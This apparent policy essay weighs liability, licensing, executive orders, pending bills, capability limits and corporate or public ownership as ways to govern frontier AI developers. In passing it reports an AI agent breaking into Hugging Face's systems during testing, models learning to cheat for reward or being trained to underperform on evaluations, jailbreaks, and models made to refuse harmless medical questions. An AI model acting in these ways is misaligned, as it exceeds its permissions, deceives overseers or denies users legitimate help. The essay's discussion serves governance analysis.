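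The SAFE AI Act, a federal discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would settle one of the open questions by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Under this rule, a company like Hugging Face, whose systems an agent entered during a test, wouldn't need to argue about who had instructed the agent. Liability to third parties is a sensible place to start, because they never agreed to the risk and can do little to protect themselves. The rule wouldn't help most of the people in the state lawsuits, who were using ChatGPT themselves, or settle who pays when a criminal deliberately uses a model to attack someone.

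### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Legal exposure can make an organisation more cautious without making it more accurate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. American courts had often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made it easier to sue the agencies and to penalise them for bad ratings.

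Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law, allowing for the issuers' finances and the state of the economy. The ratings did not become more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, which are speculative ratings for bonds that don't default within a year. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, presumably because downgrades had become less informative. The change was strongest in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from the smaller Fitch, and so had more reputation to protect.

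The law followed a severe crisis, and the agencies might have become stricter anyway to repair their reputations. The study also covers corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities that had caused most of the trouble. But another episode supports the same conclusion. When the Act exposed the agencies to liability for ratings quoted in prospectuses, they refused to let issuers quote them. New sales of some securities stalled because the rules required a rating in the prospectus, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement.

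AI auditors and evaluators resemble rating agencies more than developers do, because they also sell or publish judgments about someone else's risks. If victims could sue METR whenever a model it had called low-risk did harm, METR would probably hedge every finding or stop publishing reviews. An auditor should be liable for dishonesty or for skipping the work, but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. The study gives less reason to worry about making developers liable, because they can reduce the harm itself as well as change what they say about it. Even so, a developer afraid of lawsuits might make its model refuse harmless medical questions, since nobody would sue over a refusal.

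### Harms too large to pay for

Liability deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Even the largest developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. In the example of the $2 million safeguard, suppose the developer has only $100 million. It can lose no more than that in the accident, so the safeguard saves it just $1 million on average, and the developer won't buy it.

In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, which means victims needn't prove carelessness. An insurer that would have to pay for harm has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers have little past experience to base prices on, and none could cover the worst cases. American nuclear operators deal with part of this problem through a shared fund, to which every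 operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. The law also caps what operators owe, so victims or taxpayers bear any losses above the cap.

The same proposal would expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to cover catastrophes that nobody can insure. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) explains how this could work. Suppose a model failure does $1 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 billion. The court would add $100 million, the expected cost of the larger disaster, so that the developer would pay for the risk while it could still afford to.

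This answer is ingenious, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, using evidence that comes largely from the developer. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they would be a hundred times as large. The method also requires a smaller accident to come first, because if a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to make the developer pay for the risk.

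## Government permission before release

Liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for, so some legislators want officials to check the most capable models before anyone can use them. Licensing requires a company to get government permission before doing something, such as releasing a model. Drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine, and power companies need it to run a nuclear reactor. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful AI models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

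### What counts as a licence

Several weaker requirements look similar. They differ most in what happens if officials do nothing:

| Arrangement | What the developer has to do | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government who it is and what it makes | It may release the model |
| Testing access | Let officials examine the model before release | It may release the model |
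| Ban after release | Withdraw the model if officials order it to | The model stays available |
| Licence | Obtain permission before release | It may not release the model |

An understaffed agency therefore delays harmless models under a licensing system, but lets dangerous ones through under the other arrangements. Legislators can compromise by making approval automatic if the agency does not respond by a deadline.

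Government testing of models before release can become a licensing requirement in practice, without any change in the law. If a developer expects officials to punish it for releasing a model they haven't cleared, it will wait for clearance. Many observers think this happened in the United States in 2026.

### The case for licensing and the objections

Supporters of licensing argue that some harms can't be undone, that developers don't pay for all the harm they cause, and that testing can identify a dangerous model before release. Their case depends on all three claims. If the harm were reversible, a ban after release would be enough. If developers paid for all the harm they caused, they would already have good reason to be careful. And if testing couldn't identify dangerous models, officials would have to guess which ones to block.

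The claim about irreversible harm is strongest for models that anyone can download, because their developers lose control of them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Even if a company can withdraw a model, an attacker who used it for a day still knows about any software flaws the model found.

Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm. For instance, criminals might break into a hospital's computer systems while it waits for a model that would have found the flaw. A licence to release a model doesn't cover what the model does in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, when there was no release to approve.

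*Measuring is not enough anymore* compares AI risk to a tragedy of the commons, in which companies and their investors gain from automation while everyone else bears the risk. Liability and insurance can shift only some of the cost back to developers. A better objection to licensing is that officials don't bear the full consequences of their decisions either. An official may lose their job for approving a model that helps someone make a virus, but will probably never hear about it if they delay a model that would have sped up a vaccine. A licensing agency is therefore likely to be too cautious, unless the politicians who oversee it want growth badly enough to push it the other way.

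Whether anyone can recognise a dangerous model depends on the type of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If those with help succeed much more often, the model adds to the risk. Officials could use such a test to decide whether to license the model.

Other abilities are harder to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, says that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Computing power is easier to measure, but Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls it an increasingly unreliable guide to what a model can do, partly because a model can gain abilities after training from tools such as web search. A model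 that passed its tests may also become dangerous later if somebody discovers a way around its safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

Licensing also needs people to do the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test before release would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That might change as the number of models grows. If more than 200 models exceed the threshold in the state laws by 2030, as analysts expect, and each takes one team a month to test, CAISI would need about 17 teams working all year. A licensing law would have to raise its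 threshold over time or require tests only for models that can do something new.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the White House began to reconsider its opposition to AI regulation. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and gave the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models", according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

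Officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for these models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes what it would let a developer do:

- Ask the government whether a model is covered.
- Give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
- Choose those partners together with the government.

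The partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers had anything similar. Some companies already gave defenders a model before releasing it to the public. The America First Policy Institute says that the order standardises these arrangements, which include OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

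A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it could not provide either model to foreign persons. Anthropic withdrew both from all users, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The government's grounds included national security and a disagreement with Anthropic over a possible jailbreak, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

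Observers disagree about the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic, which had already led the Defense Department to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress is generally hostile to Trump, but its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the action may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Without a published account of the evidence, outsiders can't settle the question.

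OpenAI was the next to release a major model. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The company said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

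On the day of the preview, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same view in an October analysis for Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, which describes a "de facto" licensing system (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*).

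That description fits the companies' behaviour better than it fits the law. The order doesn't require a developer to ask before releasing a model, but asking is sensible because the government might bar the developer's foreign customers the next day. The only public evidence is two episodes, both over within three weeks, and outsiders don't know how strict officials have been since.

### Legal basis and secrecy

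The administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order alone. Just Security explains that the administration would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute granting that power, and the order cites no such statute. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss describe the actual basis as a patchwork of executive orders and export-control directives, with no overarching federal rules.

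Export control is a powerful substitute because a company can't easily put a model on the open internet and keep every foreigner out, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on release. The grounds that RUSI quotes resemble the language of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that officials violated its constitutional rights, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the decision was reasonable.

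Officials say they finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but they haven't published it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September for information about the framework's contents, participating companies and legal authority (Allen, 2026, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner says outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to the EU's AI Office, which needs access to the same models. *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

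Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact cyber tests could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the permitted reasons for refusal or the way to appeal.

Companies dislike the arrangement because they can't plan around it. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy", made through case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Some people in the industry, which had relied heavily on Trump's promise to leave it alone, now miss the kind of regulation they had under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

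Critics of the companies worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines them holding back one company's model while a competitor linked to the president's family releases its own. It doesn't claim that either has happened, but if the criteria were secret, nobody could easily find out whether it had.

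Few of these critics want the government to have no power. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created a useful basis for regulation but was wrong to leave participation voluntary.

The framework also seems to target the wrong models. According to Protect Democracy, it covers models whose code the developer keeps private. A company can withdraw those models, whereas the argument from irreversible harm applies best to models that anyone can download. The reasons for this gap may be legal. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating downloadable models.

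### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a statute. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
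| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Main difference from the others | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
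| Status on 4 December 2026 | Not law | Not law | Discussion draft |

Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be a real change, because a company could then argue in court that officials had broken the statute.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have let officials suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Unlike a licence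 to release, a power to suspend development covers models that a company only uses internally.

A regulator that can block releases but doesn't have to approve each one has less work, because it can concentrate on the few models that worry it. But it has to notice the danger in time. Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, would help, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

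None of the three is close to passing. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He may not want to sign a law that limits a power he already uses freely.

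### Agreed limits on capability

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Altman and Greg Brockman extended the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would allow superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to exceed human ability only by agreed amounts, which could increase as safety methods and human abilities improved.

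They suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the words that actually came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 for a four-word passage, their product would be 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity would be 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

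OpenAI published its own results on computer code that it had kept out of training (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity has kept falling steadily, while many other tests have become too easy for models. A developer can also measure perplexity after pretraining, when the model has learned from huge amounts of text but is not yet finished.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

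- **It misses much of what makes a model capable.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out.
- **It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.** They would look for progress wherever the limit didn't apply. Reinforcement learning has safety problems of its own, since a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating.
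- **Developers could game it.** They could make a model look worse at prediction than it really is.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an extreme way to game the limit. A developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but might struggle with subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into pieces. They also worry that unused progress could build up under the limit. If researchers spent a year finding ways to train models with a tenth of the computing power, every developer could make a large advance on the day the limit rose, and anyone who stole the methods could do so sooner.

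Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would buy time and could grow into something more complete. This seems right, and Kaplan's objections are mostly reasons to add other measures. In September Anthropic had proposed three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

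The lack of any enforcement is a bigger weakness. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. But developers have weakened earlier promises because they feared falling behind, and an agreement between rivals to hold back products may break antitrust law. The SAFE AI draft's power to limit capability growth could solve both problems, since a government can impose limits that competitors may not be allowed to agree among themselves.

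### Protection for incumbents and control over speech

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can protect established companies and keep out new ones. The cost of a $1 million review would by itself keep out few competitors, because training a model above 10²⁶ computing operations already costs at least tens of millions of dollars. It will keep out more as computing gets cheaper, unless the threshold rises.

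Delay is a more serious problem for a newcomer than for an established developer. OpenAI can sell its existing models while it waits for a decision, but a start-up whose only model is under review may have no income. The choice of trusted partners could also entrench large companies outside the AI industry. A bank with early access could fix its systems, or build new products, weeks before a smaller competitor saw the model.

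So far the American system has restricted the leading developers most, since Anthropic and OpenAI are the companies publicly known to have had models held back. A common capability limit would also slow leaders more than followers, who could catch up while the leaders waited. The risk that licensing would protect leading companies from competition is therefore a good reason to include deadlines and a threshold that rises over time, but not to reject every kind of licence.

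Government control over what models produce is the greater danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a government which can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It compares this with China, where the state decides which AI products people may use and what those products may produce. An official wouldn't have to put a demand in writing, because a company waiting for approval could guess that it would come sooner if its model produced less criticism of the president. This fear is plausible because Trump has already signed an order against "woke AI".

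In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a similar requirement for films, a law that made cinemas get a censorship board's approval before showing them. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film isn't protected speech. Nobody knows whether judges will treat a model's weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should have free-speech protections either way.

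If those protections applied to AI, a regulator could refuse a model only for dangers listed in the statute, such as help with biological weapons, and never for the opinions in its output. The regulator would have to give written reasons by a deadline, and a judge would review them promptly. The Center for American Progress would also require disclosure of any restriction and possibly let Congress overturn it. These safeguards matter more because all three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary ordered the action against Anthropic in June.

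## Company charters, public stakes and public ownership

Licences and audits limit what a developer's managers may do but leave the same people in charge. Founders and governments can also use a company's charter, a public shareholding or full public ownership to change who chooses the managers or who can overrule them. Britain moved a single company through several of these arrangements over 85 years.

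### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. By 1765 it had its own army and the right to collect taxes in Bengal. In 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for help.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. The Regulating Act of that year named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, and made the Company's directors show ministers the letters they received from India about government and taxes. Ministers could read these letters but had little power over the replies. In 1784 Parliament therefore created a Board of Control, which could rewrite any order the directors sent to India about government, war or taxes. The directors kept control of trade and of most appointments.

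After that, Parliament's best chance to demand more came every twenty years, when the Company's privileges ran out:

| Year | What the Company got | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Its trading monopoly for twenty more years | Some cargo space, for private traders |
| 1813 | Twenty more years of rule in India, and its monopoly on trade with China | Its monopoly on most trade with India |
| 1833 | Twenty more years of rule, and a 10.5% dividend paid from Indian taxes | All its remaining trade |
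| 1853 | Rule for as long as Parliament allowed | A third of the seats on its board, and its control over civil service jobs |

In 1857 a mutiny by the Company's Indian soldiers grew into a much wider rebellion. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown the following year.

The expiry dates gave Parliament much of its leverage. If Parliament did nothing, the Company lost its privileges, so the Company had to bargain. A modern company's charter usually has no expiry date, and an AI developer doesn't need anyone to grant it a monopoly. Congress could create similar leverage by offering developers a benefit that expires, such as eligibility for defence contracts, and setting new conditions at each renewal.

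The Company's history also shows that a legal veto achieves little if its holders hear about decisions too late. The 1784 Act condemned wars of conquest in India, but the Company later conquered much of the subcontinent. Letters took months by sea, so a governor could start a war before London heard about it. Similarly, a board that learns of a dangerous model only after its release has lost the chance to block that release.

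The biggest difference between the Company and an AI developer is that the Company ruled territory. The Crown could take over its land, taxes and soldiers and go on governing, whereas much of an AI developer's value lies in staff who can resign. The Crown's takeover gave Indians no vote, and American public ownership of OpenAI would likewise give no vote to people in other countries.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

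The public benefit corporation, the weakest of the current arrangements, would probably not stop a developer's managers from releasing a model that other people think is too dangerous.

Anthropic and OpenAI both take this form under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

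This duty helps a director who already wants to be careful. If she votes to delay a profitable model and a shareholder sues, she can reply that the law required her to consider the public. The duty puts much less pressure on a careless director. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest, so a hospital attacked by criminals using the model could not. Even when shareholders do sue, a Delaware court will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

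Listing a company on the stock market makes these lawsuits easier to bring. Shareholders suing a private company must together own at least 2% of it, which for Anthropic would have been about $19 billion of shares at its May 2026 valuation. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A safety campaigner with rich supporters could afford that, and so could an investor who thinks the company is too cautious.

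A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI started as one in Nevada but had dropped the designation by May 2024.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its power grew in stages, and Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority.

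The trustees can't block a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. To stop a release, they would have to learn about the model in time, then persuade the directors they chose or replace them before the release date. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders couldn't check what else the trustees were entitled to.

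The trust also lost its board majority in May, when one of its four directors resigned, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three trust-chosen directors out of six, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie. He could therefore have won a vote to release a model even if all three of the trust's directors had objected.

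There are also doubts about the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient towards the company, but a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. A waiting period between the two jobs would be an easy safeguard.

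Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. A listing often lets shareholders vote managers out, but Anthropic prevented this by giving its seven co-founders a share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company and have no general vote, Zinner reports. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic will then elect its directors in three groups for staggered three-year terms (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*), which would slow a hostile takeover.

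Investors therefore can't vote to force a release. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, who are among the people it is meant to check. The original design had a similar override. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Some override makes sense, because trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise stay in control however badly they did. The override would be a better safeguard if its holders were less likely to want the release.

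Zinner estimates that Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September. The trustees may have no shares, but the directors they choose would still have to consider how the company could meet these commitments without its best model.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

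OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which would have left OpenAI with hardly any employees.

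OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's review took more than a year. OpenAI abandoned the plan, and in October 2025 Delaware issued a statement of no objection to a different plan, under which the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also records that the nonprofit would keep control.

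The main conditions, several of which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, were:

- The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release, even if the model passes the company's own tests.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

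These conditions give a clearer answer than Anthropic's trust does, because a named committee can stop the release directly. Elected officials can also go to court if OpenAI ignores the conditions. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, leaving only two separate directors, the minimum allowed. The nonprofit also owns a large part of OpenAI, so a delay that lowered the company's value would leave the nonprofit with less to give away, a conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

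Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company. Weissman overlooks the board's attempt in November 2023 to use its power over the company's leadership, but that attempt failed, which supports his broader point.

Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the conditions since 2025. This is hard to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee that never objects has found no problems or is failing to challenge them. The attorneys general could learn more by asking for the committee's records after a serious incident, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

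### A government stake

Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI, with other developers handing over similar stakes. Talks about the idea were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). VandeHei and Allen report that he imagines a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. They say the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

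The best argument for a public stake is that nobody knows how much money AI companies will make. If AI shifts a lot of income from workers to shareholders, a public fund that holds shares gains automatically, and Congress doesn't have to guess the right tax rate in advance.

A 5% public stake in OpenAI would do little for safety. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can't block anything, and Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when it decided whether to limit an OpenAI release. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a delay reduced its value by 4%, the public fund would lose $2 billion, and voters might notice the smaller dividend before they noticed that the model was safer.

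Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make AI companies hand over half of their stock to a public fund with voting rights and seats on their boards (Fortune (2026)). His office values the fund at $7 trillion and says it could pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Tom's Hardware. A 5% stake in the same companies, paying out at the same rate, would give each American $100 a year.

According to Fortune (2026), Sanders says the votes would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. But half the stock wouldn't give it that power at Anthropic unless the law also overrode the company's charter. Half of the ordinary shares would carry only about 25% of the general vote because of the founders' share, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

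A government that wanted a veto without an investor's motives could take a "golden share", a single share that lets its holder block particular decisions and need not carry a right to profits. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel in 2025, with powers over matters such as moving the headquarters. A golden share covering model releases would let an official block a release directly, but it would also let the president bargain with a developer in private. It would therefore need the same published criteria and access to the courts as a licence.

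### Regulation as a public utility

A utility stays in private hands, but a public commission controls its prices and much of what it does. Governments usually do this because everyone needs the service and few companies can provide it, so unhappy customers can't go elsewhere. Kris suggests a new kind of public benefit corporation, with specified duties and benefits, for companies essential to national security. At the extreme, he would regulate them as utilities, much as the United States once regulated the telephone company AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs.

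AT&T is the best argument for this approach. It connected most of the country while under close regulation, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. An AI utility could keep its engineers and private management while a commission made sure hospitals and small companies got access on fair terms.

The commission could stop a release only if the statute gave it that power. Utility regulators often decide whether a company may build or close a line, and Congress could let the commission approve new models in the same way. But a utility's central duty is to serve everyone who will pay, which would favour release. An ordinary version of that duty would have barred Anthropic from offering Mythos only to selected partners, or from refusing the Defense Department a lawful use.

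Utility pricing could also make the race between developers worse. Regulators traditionally let a utility earn a set percentage on the capital it invests. If the permitted return is 8%, a company that spends another $10 billion on data centres may earn another $800 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can lead utilities to invest too much, which makes it a poor incentive if the aim is to slow AI developers down. A commission could set prices another way, but it would have to work out a fair price for a product that changes every few months.

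### Nationalisation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few rich men can't be trusted with it. He adds that outsiders can't tell whether the companies' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. In 1946 Congress set a precedent for taking such a technology out of private hands when it gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of nearly all the country's bomb material and the plants that made it.

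The strongest argument for nationalisation is that it could end the race between American developers. A single public owner could decide to wait without falling behind an American rival or breaking antitrust law, and could share safety research among laboratories that now keep it secret. It couldn't make Chinese developers wait, so competition between countries would continue.

Public ownership faces large practical obstacles. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and Anthropic's expected value before its listing was $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of annual federal spending. Staff could also resign immediately after a takeover, and some would be rich enough never to work again.

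Under nationalisation, the managers who want the release would be government officials. Congress could still pass a law, and a court might intervene if the officials broke one, but no separate regulator would exist unless Congress created it. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem because it both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics called it too lenient, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate body. A nationalised AI laboratory would need an outside regulator at least as much as a private one does.

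### Joining company power to state power

The main objection to public ownership is that it puts a company's power and the state's power in the same hands. Ian Bremmer already sees this danger in the closeness between technology companies and the American government. British politicians argued over a similar danger in 1783, when Charles James Fox proposed putting the East India Company under commissioners named in his bill, who would also have controlled its valuable jobs in India. Opponents said his party would use the jobs to buy support. The House of Lords rejected the bill under pressure from the king, who then dismissed the government. The Act of 1784 succeeded partly because it left most of the jobs with the directors.

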